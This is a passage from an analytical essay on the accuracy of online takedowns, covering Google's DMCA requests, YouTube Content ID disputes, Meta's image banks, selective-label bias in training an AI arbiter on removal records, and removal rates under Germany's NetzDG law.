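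The objection about fair use is stronger. A cover version normally needs a licence, courts have been wary of treating remixes as fair use, and the researchers flagged possible fair use without a full legal analysis. The post mentions a case against Georgia State University in which the judge took 213 pages to assess 48 disputed uses. Without the fair-use flags, at least 21 percent of the Web Search requests would still be questionable, but mostly because their paperwork was vague or incomplete. The critic is right that such flaws should be counted separately from abuse, and the figure for plain error is 4.2 percent.

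The critic countered this evidence by treating Google's reported grant rate of about 97 percent as a measure of how many requests were correct. But a platform that grants nearly every request will have a high rate regardless of how many are correct.

It is harder to tell whether posters' silence means they were wronged. Urban and colleagues interviewed no posters and had to rely on what the services told them. The blog post offers two other explanations: pirates find it easier to upload a file again than to file a counter-notice, and many people who believe they have a defence don't have one. It quotes a lawyer who offered help to video makers, received more than 700 emails in a week and concluded that most of the senders had infringed. These explanations fit file-sharing sites much better than a newspaper, which has only one original article to lose.

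Urban and colleagues warned against generalising from their samples. The archive contains only requests that a few companies chose to contribute, and 99.8 percent of those requests were sent to Google Web Search. YouTube, which uses Content ID matching, was not included. The results describe what Google's search engine received in half of one year. The interviews are better evidence for the many smaller services where staff still read every notice.

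### Five billion requests in 2025

Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to Erickson and Kretschmer's 2021 review of the evidence. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reported that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute. Pirates multiplied their web addresses in the meantime, but Urban and colleagues traced part of the early growth to Google's web forms, bulk submission and programme for trusted senders, each of which made additional requests almost effortless.

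The outcomes in 2025 were as follows:

| What Google did | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Removed the link | About 54% |
| Found that the page was not in its index | About 35% |
| Had already received a report of the same address | About 8% |
| Took no action | About 3% |

The 35 percent of requests that named pages outside Google's index were not necessarily mistakes, because pirate sites keep moving to new addresses, and the senders' software finds or guesses these before Google does. Google puts the addresses on a list that keeps them out of results, so nearly nine in ten requests end in a removal or an advance block. The owner of an innocent page on that list would have little chance of finding out, since visitor numbers would not drop.

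The 3 percent isn't an error rate either, because it includes only the mistakes that Google caught. Every year some senders report Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles, dictionaries and government sites. TorrentFreak notes that Google usually spots these if the site has a certain audience and reputation. A small shop or a new blog is less protected.

One company, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of the year's requests, nearly two-thirds of the total. It works for many large book publishers, and the three most reported domains belonged to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books. TorrentFreak considers the company's record good because it appears to report only a narrow set of problem sites, mostly shadow libraries, which offer books and papers without permission.

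The share of takedown requests that are wrong depends heavily on where a program searches. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program recognises 90 percent of pirated copies and mistakes 2 percent of lawful pages for pirated ones. In a shadow library where 95 percent of pages are pirated, a search of 10,000 pages would report 8,550 pirated pages and 10 lawful ones, so roughly one request in 860 would be wrong. If the same program searched 10,000 pages from the web at large, where perhaps 1 percent are pirated, it would report 90 pirated pages and 198 lawful ones, so more than two-thirds of its requests would be wrong. The mix-up over *The House of Usher* is the kind of mistake to expect when software searches too widely for a common word.

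So an arbiter can't infer abuse from volume alone, or safety from a low error rate, because one wrong request in 860 would still mean about 3.7 million mistakes among 3.2 billion. The choice of targets is only indirect evidence of accuracy, and confirming accuracy would take a hand check like the one in 2016. In the 2013 data, Link-Busters was among the firms still reporting file-sharing sites that had shut down. Urban and colleagues counted 1,709 such requests from it and more than 57,000 from another firm, MarkMonitor.

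### False notices on purpose

In November 2023 Google sued two men in a federal court in California. In its *Complaint* (2023), Google accused them and their associates of opening at least 65 Google accounts and sending thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The men appeared to be connected with sites that sold printed T-shirts, and they were trying to remove rival sellers from search results. Search Engine Land reported in *Google Search goes after fraudulent and manipulative DMCA takedown requests* that Google suspected fraud in notices against another 500,000 addresses, and said it believed the suit was Google's first of this kind.

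The defendants, thought to live in Vietnam, never responded. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reported in 2024 that Google asked for no money. The court ruled for Google by default and ordered the men to stop sending false notices and opening new accounts, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. The order gave nothing to the sellers who lost their listings, and such orders are hard to enforce against people abroad who can register under other names.

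Other false notices target criticism. In June 2026 someone using the name DRF Corporation told Google that an article in Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, had been copied from a Reddit post, though the post was about a different subject. The article criticised Clickout Media, a company that works on search rankings for casinos, and it disappeared from Google's results immediately. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reported that this was the second Press Gazette story about the company to disappear this way. The first seems to be the case described in Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026).

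Google restored both articles within days, but it had not told Press Gazette about either removal. The publication learned of the removals from people in the search business who were following the story. The statute doesn't require a search engine to notify the owner of a page it drops. A complainant also doesn't have to prove who they are, as Waugh points out, so the name on a notice is poor evidence of who sent it.

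Getting a page back can take months. Helsinki Times (2026), an English-language newspaper in Finland, wrote in October that false notices had kept some of its consumer guides and specialised reporting, along with pages from affiliated sites, out of Google Search for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. This is the newspaper's account of its own dispute. If it is accurate, the paper lost months of search traffic because of the default, even though it had followed the procedure for posters.

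Nobody seems to know how many false notices there are. DRF Corporation's name was on more than 10,000 requests, a number that Link-Busters sends in about two minutes, but one false notice doesn't prove that the others were false. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, said in mid-2026 that it saw complaints about fake notices daily, that the problem was growing, and that some companies were using such notices for blackmail. A writer whom victims contact will see many cases even if false notices are rare. But press reports may also miss cases, because they come mostly from publishers and search specialists, who check their rankings and have somewhere to complain. A T-shirt shop may not realize that its listing has been removed.

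Known fraud makes up a tiny share of takedown requests. The 617,000 addresses in Google's suit, proven and suspected together, amount to about an hour of requests at the 2025 rate. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, a random sample the size of the 2016 study's would probably have contained none. The 2013 Web Search sample had only one request that looked like an attack on a competitor. Fraud on this scale can ruin particular businesses without measurably changing the overall accuracy rate, so finding it requires examining individual senders and their targets.

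Filing false notices also doesn't take AI, because the form requires so little information. The T-shirt sellers did it using dozens of accounts. Some people may now be using language models to write false notices, but there appears to be no count of such notices, or of false notices in general.

Since the interviews, the US Supreme Court has narrowed contributory liability, the rule that can make a company answer for copying by others, in a case about an internet provider and the music industry. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (May 2026) reported that Google had dropped its safe-harbour defence against a group of textbook publishers after the ruling. In the model, the ruling lowers L, so Google should refuse more doubtful requests. But the Press Gazette article about Clickout Media disappeared in June 2026.

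## Does a low dispute rate mean that automated claims are correct?

The takedown requests that Urban and colleagues checked by hand went to Google's search engine. On YouTube, rights holders mostly rely on software that finds copies, and uploaders rarely dispute its claims. YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the software is accurate. Critics think uploaders don't dispute claims because they are afraid or worn out. Either explanation would produce a low dispute rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the claims are correct.

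### How a Content ID claim works

Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against rights holders' reference files, made over 99 percent of its claims automatically in the second half of 2023, according to YouTube. Rights holders made the rest by hand.

Most Content ID claims leave the video online, and a claim is not a legal notice. YouTube's help page *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that the rights holder can block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the revenue, or only track its viewing figures. Rights holders chose to run advertisements for over 90 percent of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. However, YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes while any claim on them is active.

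An uploader who disagrees with a claim can dispute it, but the claimant decides the dispute. Under YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, or it expires. If the claim is reinstated, the uploader may be able to appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a legal removal request, which takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The uploader can respond to that request with a counter-notice. YouTube leaves disputes and appeals to the claimant because it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine what counts as fair use.

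A correct match doesn't guarantee a correct claim. The software can detect that two recordings are the same, but it can't determine whether the person who supplied the reference file owns the recording or whether the uploader has a licence. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. Those claims were invalid even though the matches were correct.

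### Eight million successful disputes

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. TorrentFreak took these figures from YouTube's transparency report. An earlier edition, for July to December 2023, has similar proportions and shows what happened at each step:

| Step, July to December 2023 | Number | Share |
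|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Uploader disputed the claim | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Uploader went straight to an appeal (blocked videos only) | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
| Claimant released the disputed claim or let it expire | 2,775,188 | 66% of disputes |
| Uploader appealed after a failed dispute | 84,665 | 6% of failed disputes |
| Claimant gave way on appeal | 97,175 | 54% of all appeals |
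| Uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video | 68,347 | 38% of all appeals |
| Claimant had the video removed | 13,486 | 8% of all appeals |
| Uploader sent a counter-notice | 2,996 | 22% of those removals |

The 2025 figures give about 8.7 million successful disputes, or 0.35 percent of claims. That percentage is not necessarily the error rate, though YouTube has come close to treating it as one. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), which announced the first of these reports, stressed how few claims uploaders disputed, particularly where detection was automatic.

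But a successful dispute doesn't show that the claim was wrong, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant either releases the claim or fails to reply within 30 days, and it publishes one figure for both. Suppose a record label has a valid claim on a wedding video with 60 views. Reading the dispute would cost the label more in staff time than the ads will ever earn, so it lets the claim lapse. The dispute then counts as successful even though nobody has looked at the video. A failed dispute doesn't show that the claim was right either, because the claimant judges its own claim.

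Even if every released claim was a mistake, YouTube's figures are consistent with very different error rates. The share of claims that are wrong would be 0.35 percent divided by the share of wronged uploaders who dispute and win. In Penney's survey, 34 percent of people said they would contest a wrong removal. If that share of wronged uploaders got their claims lifted, about 1 percent of claims would be wrong. If 5 percent did, 7 percent of claims would be wrong, and if only 1 percent did, more than a third would be.

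### An audit from outside

Researchers can measure errors without relying on disputes by uploading videos whose correct status they already know. In the 2025 abstract *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert report uploading several thousand such videos in private mode. They found that Content ID claimed 45 percent of the videos that should not have drawn a claim and failed to claim 45 percent of those that should have.

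They found that the matching technology was advanced and blamed its errors on the rules around it. The wrong claims came mainly from copyright trolls, who claim material they have no right to. Content ID also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection. The missed copies were unevenly distributed because major record labels used the system more effectively than independent ones. Dispute rates can't show those misses, because uploaders can only dispute claims that have been made.

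The audit's 45 percent error rate and YouTube's 0.35 percent do not necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of the videos that deserved no claim and the second is a share of the claims. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many uploaded videos deserve a claim and how many do not. The table below applies the audit's rates to three invented mixtures of the two.

| Videos that deserve a claim | Videos that don't | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Wrong share of all claims |
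|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 550 | about 2 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 550 | 45 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 45% |

The audit and YouTube's most favorable reading of its own numbers could both be right if very few videos in the mixture were clean. Only clean videos that resemble those in the audit count here, so their share could be small even on a site full of people's own recordings. A troll gains most by registering material that many people reuse, such as old folk tunes. A silent video of a cat gives Content ID little to match, so the audit's 45 percent can't simply be applied to every lawful upload.

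A proper comparison would need either data on the mix of real uploads, which YouTube knows best, or a random sample of real claims that someone other than the claimant had checked. Neither seems to be public. Until one is, the audit is good evidence that wrong claims are common for some kinds of video, but weak evidence about what share of the 2.5 billion claims were wrong.

Bechtold and colleagues attribute the imbalances mainly to YouTube's policy on who gets access to Content ID. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access and 4,454 used it. YouTube defends keeping the group small on the grounds that a single bad reference file can produce thousands of wrong claims, whereas a bad request through the public web form affects a handful of videos. YouTube's reviewers also rejected more than 6 percent of web form requests in 2025 as probable false claims of ownership, which supports its argument.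 Opening Content ID to everyone would help independent musicians, but probably trolls too. The audit's result suggests that the existing restrictions haven't kept the trolls out.

### Indifference and easier ways out

Many uploaders have no reason to dispute even a plainly wrong claim. Someone who posts a holiday video with music and earns nothing from YouTube loses nothing when a stranger starts collecting the advertising money, and a dispute would take ten minutes. Uploaders object far more often when the video itself is removed. In 2025 they sent counter-notices against 9.9 percent of web-form removals, nearly 20 times the rate at which they disputed Content ID claims. YouTube attributes this kind of gap to the abuse that an open form attracts, which is probably part of the explanation, but uploaders also have much more to lose when a video is removed.

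Uploaders can also clear a claim without disputing it, by muting the song, cutting out the segment or substituting another track. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in November 2026 YouTube began offering uploaders outside the European Economic Area a choice of AI-generated instrumentals to replace a claimed song. YouTube counts claims that uploaders clear by editing as unchallenged, so its figures don't distinguish a pianist who gives up and mutes a recording of Bach from someone who admits to having copied a pop song.

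In the second half of 2023, YouTube uploaders disputed 0.97 percent of claims that rights holders made by hand and 0.42 percent of automatic ones. Both kinds of claim lead to the same dispute process with the same risks, so fear of those risks can't easily explain the gap. Automatic claims may well be more accurate, but rights holders use the manual tool on videos that the software missed, sometimes because the excerpt was very short, and uploaders are most likely to have a fair-use argument for short excerpts.

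### Fear of losing the channel

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, answered YouTube's first report in 2021 with a different explanation for the low dispute rate. Creators told EFF that they accept wrong claims because a dispute can lead to a removal request, which brings a strike, and enough strikes close the channel. Chris Person, who makes compilations of video-game clips, had already rebuilt an audience once after losing a job and would do anything to avoid having to do it again. One music reviewer accepts every claim because fighting takes months, and so loses most or all of the direct income from the videos. Some creators said that YouTube exceeded its own 30-day limit and that they couldn't reach a person to complain to.

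These accounts come from people who make videos for a living, and EFF chose them to make a case, so they can't show how many uploaders feel the same way. YouTube's figures suggest the danger is smaller than the creators described. In the second half of 2023, about 4.27 million challenges led to 13,486 removals after an appeal, or roughly one in 320. Claimants could also file a removal request straight after a dispute, but YouTube calls that very rare. In 2025, only 10,698 cases reached the stage where the claimant's next step was to sue, and fewer than 1 percent of those claimants did.

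Uploaders who appealed faced a higher risk, with about one chance in 13 of losing the video. They were presumably the most confident or had the least to lose, so a more cautious uploader can't infer much from their results. When a first dispute failed, 94 percent of uploaders stopped there. Among the appeals that failed, 84 percent ended because the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of the uploaders who gave up must have been pirates who were bluffing. Others may have been in the right but unwilling to risk their channels, and the data don't separate the two groups.

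Interviews in Europe suggest that the effect begins before anyone uploads anything. For *We Learn Through Mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed 14 artists in EU countries who promote their work on social media. Most of them censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting, because they expected punishment over copyright and felt unable to use the appeal procedures. They had only a basic idea of the rules and didn't read the platforms' terms. Videos that artists never post can't be claimed or disputed, so they don't appear in any report. The sample is small, consists of people who agreed to be interviewed after a survey, and includes only one full-time video maker, so it shows how the fear works but not how widespread it is.

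### When the uploader does object

Objecting doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider the objection. The musician Samantha Shokin recorded "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns, and her YouTube video of it gathered 125,000 views. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had removed it because a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes a firm that runs about 500 channels of AI-generated material and advertises automated takedowns. Shokin sent two counter-notices. YouTube refused both, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the company, which didn't answer her. When a reporter emailed, the company withdrew its claim within minutes, saying the video had received no views, according to *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content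 Mill's Automated Claim* (Novaknown, 2026).

This was a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so the 67 percent success rate doesn't apply. Counter-notices do much worse. YouTube forwarded only 21 percent of those it received about removals from the second half of 2023 and rejected 76 percent. Many deserved rejection, for instance because the uploader had left out an address or thought that crediting the owner was the same as having permission. But YouTube also rejected Shokin's, so a rejected counter-notice isn't proof of infringement.

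Some creators contest claims publicly instead of filing a dispute. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied videos in which creators describe their experiences and challenge the claims against them. Shokin got her video back through publicity after the formal procedure had failed. The dispute rate leaves out creators who contest a claim only in public.

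### A cartoon that Meta kept removing

Matching systems also enforce platforms' own rules, and one such case shows that a lack of disputes can be weak evidence that removals are correct. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, in which three officers with batons beat a figure on the ground. Meta, Facebook's owner, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software removes copies automatically. Someone had wrongly added the cartoon to one of these banks, and the software removed the user's post in January 2022.

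The Oversight Board, the body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on the case later in 2022. It reported that 215 people had appealed removals of the cartoon and 98 percent had succeeded. Even so, Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the software could keep removing it while staff kept restoring it.

Since the picture was the same each time, people who had it removed and didn't appeal almost certainly had as good a case as the 211 or so who won. Adding up the few hundred appeals would have been enough to show this. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine images in its banks when appeals against them are frequent and usually succeed. YouTube already has a similar rule for Content ID. When it removes a bad reference file, it releases every claim the file produced, including those nobody disputed, but somebody still has to notice the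 file.

The cartoon is a single case that the Board picked because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often Meta's banks contain mistakes. But it does show that a high success rate on appeal can be a sign that some removals nobody appealed may also have been wrong, whereas YouTube presents its own high success rate as evidence that uploaders have "real recourse".

### What a model learns from silence

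Platforms have records of millions of past removals, and an obvious way to build an AI arbiter is to train it on them. The records show which removals the platform later reversed. If the developer labels the rest as correct, the model learns to treat uncontested removals as lawful.

This is a version of the selective labels problem, which Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues named in 2017. Bail is the standard example. A court finds out whether a defendant would have fled only if the judge releases that defendant, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can learn from. Takedown records are worse in one respect, because an uncontested removal looks like a confirmed one, whereas a jailed defendant's outcome is visibly missing.

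Suppose a platform has removed 10,000 videos by professional creators and 10,000 by hobbyists after complaints, and 1,000 removals in each group were wrong. Half of the wronged professionals and 2 percent of the wronged hobbyists appeal, and for simplicity, all of them win. The record then contains 500 mistakes against professionals and 20 against hobbyists. A model trained on this record will estimate that a complaint against a hobbyist is 25 times less likely to be wrong than one against a professional, although the real error rate is 10 percent in both groups.

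Ordinary testing won't expose the mistake if the test cases come from the same record. A model that granted every complaint would agree with the record 97.4 percent of the time but be right only 90 percent of the time. More years of data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The bias can also grow once the model is in use. If the platform sends the most doubtful complaints to human reviewers, it will mostly send complaints against professionals. The reviewers will find mistakes, and their corrections will go into the next round of training. Complaints against hobbyists will go through without review, so they will produce no corrections and look even safer. A complainant who notices this has a reason to target hobbyists.

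The same record usually captures wrongful keeps more completely. A rights holder whose complaint fails has a reason to complain again and may employ a firm to do it, so the platform hears about many of the items it should have removed. It hears about few of the items it should have left up. A model trained on both kinds of feedback will be corrected for a much larger share of its wrongful keeps than of its wrongful removals, and it will drift towards removal unless someone also checks a random sample of uncontested removals.

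## Why did platforms reject most complaints under Germany's hate-speech law?

The simple model predicts that networks would grant almost every NetzDG complaint, because the law threatened fines for keeping unlawful posts and none for deleting lawful ones. Human Rights Watch, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression and many German lawyers feared that networks would delete whatever people complained about.

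On 1 January 2018, when the law took full effect, Twitter and Facebook took down a post about Muslim men by Beatrix von Storch, a politician in the far-right AfD party. Twitter then suspended *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had mocked the post. These cases seemed to confirm fears of wrongful deletions. Echikson and Knodt (2018) describe both in *Germany's NetzDG*, a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, but by that November they had found no further press reports of dubious deletions.

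### The first reports

NetzDG required large networks to publish complaint figures every six months. The table shows the first set, covering January to June 2018. The counts come from Heldt (2019); *Reading between the lines and the numbers*; Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018); *NetzDG-Berichte*; and Echikson and Knodt.

| Platform | Items complained about | Removed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 (10.8%) | 98% of removals within 24 hours |
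| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 (27.1%) | 93% of removals within 24 hours |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 (46.1%) | 94% of removals within 24 hours |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 (21.2%) | 76% of reports within 24 hours |
| Change.org (petitions) | 1,257 | 332 (26.4%) | 93% of removals within 24 hours |

Facebook, YouTube and Twitter together removed about 18 percent of the reported items, while Google granted 97.5 percent of the copyright requests in the 2013 sample. Removal rates under the hate-speech law stayed low from 2018 to 2020. In each half-year, Facebook removed between 20 and 38 percent of reported items, YouTube 21 to 27 percent and Twitter 9 to 16 percent, according to *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (Liesching, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a study of the law in practice.

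A platform that didn't look at complaints would treat them all alike, so a removal rate of 11 or 27 percent means that somebody or something was sorting them. If 11 percent of Twitter's complaints were justified but it couldn't tell which ones, it would do better to remove every reported post than to keep them all if wrongly keeping a post hurt it more than about eight times as much as wrongly deleting one.

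### What the complaint form changed

The model's other prediction, that easy filing brings many complaints, was largely right. YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their existing tools for flagging posts. Facebook put its form on a separate page, several clicks from the post. Heldt notes that the form also warned users that a false statement could be punishable, although that rule doesn't cover statements to a private company. Facebook had the most users of the three but received only 886 complaints, some listing several items. In the next half-year it received 500, while Twitter and YouTube each received more than 250,000.

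Part of this gap exists because the platforms counted complaints differently. Twitter counted every complaint, while Facebook counted only those sent through the special NetzDG form. Griffin reports in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that the German authorities fined Facebook for steering users away from the NetzDG procedure towards its ordinary reporting tool, and for leaving the resulting reports out of its figures. Google told Echikson and Knodt that the rise in complaints on YouTube came largely from a simpler interface and not from the law.

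In the model, a form that is hard to use also improves the mix of complaints, because people use it only when a post hurts them badly. These figures give little support for that, since Facebook removed a larger share than Twitter but a smaller share than YouTube, whose form was easy. An obscure form may select for people who happen to know about it, and their complaints aren't necessarily better than anyone else's.

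More complaints didn't lower Twitter's removal rate either. In the second half of 2020, Twitter received 811,469 complaints, three times as many as in early 2018, and removed about 15 percent of the items. But removals slowed, with only 62 percent made within 24 hours and a quarter taking more than a week.

### Mistakes were cheap and posts were readable

The law's maximum fine was less of a threat than it seemed, because the law punished systematic failures rather than single mistakes. The law also required networks to check whether a reported post was unlawful, and Griffin suggests that deleting every reported post without checking would have broken this duty too.

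Keeping an unlawful post still carried some risk, because NetzDG left the older liability rules in place, but deleting posts also carried legal risk. By late 2018, Facebook users had sued over deleted posts, and the courts disagreed. Judges in Munich held that Facebook couldn't delete posts that were legal in Germany, while judges in Dresden allowed it to remove hate speech that broke no law. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court struck down Facebook's terms to the extent that they balanced the company's and users' interests unfairly. Lawsuits like these raise V, the model's cost of a wrongful removal.

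YouTube told Liesching and colleagues that heavy fines and rigid deadlines gave networks a strong incentive to block doubtful posts on request, and so to block in almost all cases. But YouTube was rejecting about three-quarters of complaints at the time. Either most of the complaints it rejected raised no real doubt about whether the post was legal, or the incentive was weaker than YouTube claimed. YouTube's owner, Google, disliked the law and later challenged an extension of it in court, so it had a reason to stress the danger of overblocking.

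The networks also had enough staff to review the complaints. Facebook assigned about 65 people to NetzDG complaints, or fewer than five items per person per month, and consulted outside lawyers 54 times. YouTube had about 100 people, or roughly 17 items per person per working day. Twitter had just over 50, or about 42 items per person per day, with about 11 minutes for each. By comparison, Google's search engine received about 400 times as many copyright requests in six months of 2013 as Twitter received NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2018.

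Platforms need facts as well as staff to judge complaints, and in many NetzDG cases most of the evidence is in the post itself. A moderator can see a swastika or read a call to violence, but Google's staff can't tell from a review whether a restaurant served cold soup. The contrast is weaker for defamation, where the truth of a claim matters, and for insults, where context matters.

All three networks checked a post against their own rules first and considered German law only if the post passed. They removed a post worldwide if it broke those rules and blocked it in Germany if it broke only German law. The first check is quicker because moderators apply a company rulebook instead of a criminal code. This order also makes the removal rates harder to interpret.

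### Removals that the reports left out

German critics theorize that networks escaped the law by deleting more posts under their own rules, where no NetzDG fine or reporting duty applied. They call this "flight". If they are right, the published removal rates would look moderate even though networks were also removing lawful posts under their own rules.

Platforms seem to have left house-rule removals out of their figures on NetzDG complaints less often than critics feared. Twitter stated that it counted removals under both its house rules and the law, and YouTube published the two kinds side by side. Echikson and Knodt write that Facebook left house-rule removals out of its NetzDG report, but Liesching and colleagues think that all three networks probably included them. On Twitter and YouTube, at least, a rejected complaint generally meant that the platform had found no violation of its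 own rules either.

Most deletions did not result from NetzDG complaints, however. In the first half of 2018, Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred and removed six million worldwide under its own hate-speech rules. In the first half of 2020, it acted against more than 32 million items, most of them found by its software. The German share of these worldwide totals is unknown, but a change in German deletions could easily go unnoticed in them.

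Heldt notes that the networks' rules use terms much like those in NetzDG, and suggests that companies might broaden their rules to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech. A removal that would have been wrongful under the law then becomes ordinary enforcement of the platform's rules, and the poster is no better off. Showing that NetzDG caused such a change would require comparing the rules and deletions before and after 2018. A 2021 amendment at least made networks report which complaints they had decided under their own rules and which under the law.

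### Test complaints about posts that should have gone

The Federal Office of Justice hired a data company, Intelligent Data Analytics, to search the networks for plainly unlawful posts and file complaints about them. Liesching and colleagues obtained the unpublished results through a freedom-of-information request.

| Test period | Test complaints | Removed, all networks | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube | Twitter |
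|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2019 | 1,028 | 19% | 45% | 13% | 17% | 6% |
| July to December 2019 | 1,046 | 45% | 59% | 55% | 38% | 20% |
| January to June 2020 | 1,028 | 50.5% | 56% | 50% | 61.5% | 33% |

If the testers judged the posts correctly, the networks were wrongly leaving many posts up, the opposite of what the law's critics feared. The testers' legal judgement is the weak point, because they didn't explain in their reports how they decided that a post was plainly unlawful, though the office later said that a law firm was involved. The samples were also small once divided by network and offence, and the rounds differed. In the first round, testers sent nearly all their Twitter complaints through the ordinary reporting link and sent only 29 complaints to YouTube.

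In the third round, networks removed 78 percent of the reported propaganda and banned symbols, but only 30 percent of the reported insults and defamation. This fits the idea that moderators act on what they can recognise. If the complaints were sound, people who had been insulted or defamed were also the least likely to get help from the law.

Who sends the complaint may also matter. When two accredited German organisations reported just over 200 items in an EU monitoring exercise shortly before the law took full effect, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed all of them. The sample is tiny and the items may have been unusually clear, but the removal rate was far higher than for complaints from ordinary users.

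### The same rate, read both ways

Martin Eifert, a law professor who evaluated NetzDG for the justice ministry in 2020, saw the removal rate of about a quarter as evidence against over-removal. Griffin notes that Marc Liesching, also a law professor, saw the same rate as evidence for it. Both readings are possible because the rate doesn't show which posts platforms removed.

Suppose YouTube removes 270 of every 1,000 items complained about, close to its rate in early 2018, and catches half of the unlawful ones, as in the later test rounds. If 100 of the 1,000 are unlawful, YouTube removes 50 of those and 220 lawful posts, so 81 percent of its removals are lawful posts. If 500 are unlawful, it removes 250 of those and 20 lawful posts, and the share falls to 7 percent even though the removal rate is the same. Some of the lawful posts removed would still have broken YouTube's rules.

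Liesching and colleagues, who worked independently of the government's evaluation and without a commission, therefore looked for indirect signs. They settled on five:

- how many removals rest on house rules and how many on the law
- how quickly networks delete after a complaint
- whether the authorities have fined anyone for failing to delete
- whether the law's safeguards against hasty deletion work in practice
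- what the networks themselves say

On these criteria they found more signs of over-removal than against it, but acknowledged that the data were too limited to prove it. Their strongest evidence is that networks made almost no use of two safeguards the law offered for difficult cases, extra time and outside panels. The three-lawyer panels that Google and Facebook planned to use expected only five to ten cases a month.

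The other signs are weaker. Moderators may have deleted posts quickly because they were hasty or because they found house rules easy to apply. Networks may have avoided fines because they deleted many posts or because the authorities were lenient, and the test complaints suggest leniency. The criteria describe the pressure on moderators and how they responded to it, and can be applied without reading any of the deleted posts.

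Eifert had called the fear of systematic over-removal mere speculation without a legal review of the removed posts. Liesching and colleagues correctly replied that a lack of studies doesn't make a claim false, but the claim still needed evidence. Twitter sent its German takedowns to the Lumen archive and told the researchers that anyone could check them there, case by case, for over-removal. If lawyers reviewed a random sample, as in Urban and colleagues' study of copyright requests, they could estimate the error rate for at least that part of the removals.

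### Deleted comments that broke no law

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tracked comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets and politicians, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. Software collected comments from each page or channel every eight to ten minutes for two weeks in June and July 2023. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected, 43,497 were later deleted. Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of the deleted comments.

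| | Comments deleted, Facebook | Lawful share of those | Comments deleted, YouTube | Lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

On average, more than 56 percent of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions that attacked no one. Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, took the German figures as a sign that platforms were being too cautious, possibly because of the fines.

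A lawful comment can still break a platform's rules, and German courts have mostly accepted that platforms may enforce rules stricter than the law. The study's lawful comments include spam, such as offers of an €850,000 donation to anyone who sends a private message, and few people would call deleting it wrongful. To find wrongful removals, the researchers would also have had to check each comment against the platform's rules and the page's own rules, which only a quarter of the pages published.

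The researchers also couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. A user who deletes a comment because of a typo adds to the lawful share. Since very few comments are criminal, nearly all comments deleted for almost any ordinary reason will be lawful. Mchangama points out that Meta finds about 95 percent of the hate speech it acts on before any user reports it. That makes it more plausible that the company deleted the comments, but it also means that complaints had little to do with the deletions.

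The comparison between countries also doesn't show that NetzDG caused the deletions. German Facebook pages lost half as large a share of their comments as French ones, although the German fines were meant to increase removals. An earlier study with a similar method, covering five Danish media pages on Facebook, found that 98.9 percent of the deleted comments were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube, although Denmark had no such law. The evidence that lawful comments were often deleted from these pages is solid, but the link to the fines is a guess.

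### Whether hate declined

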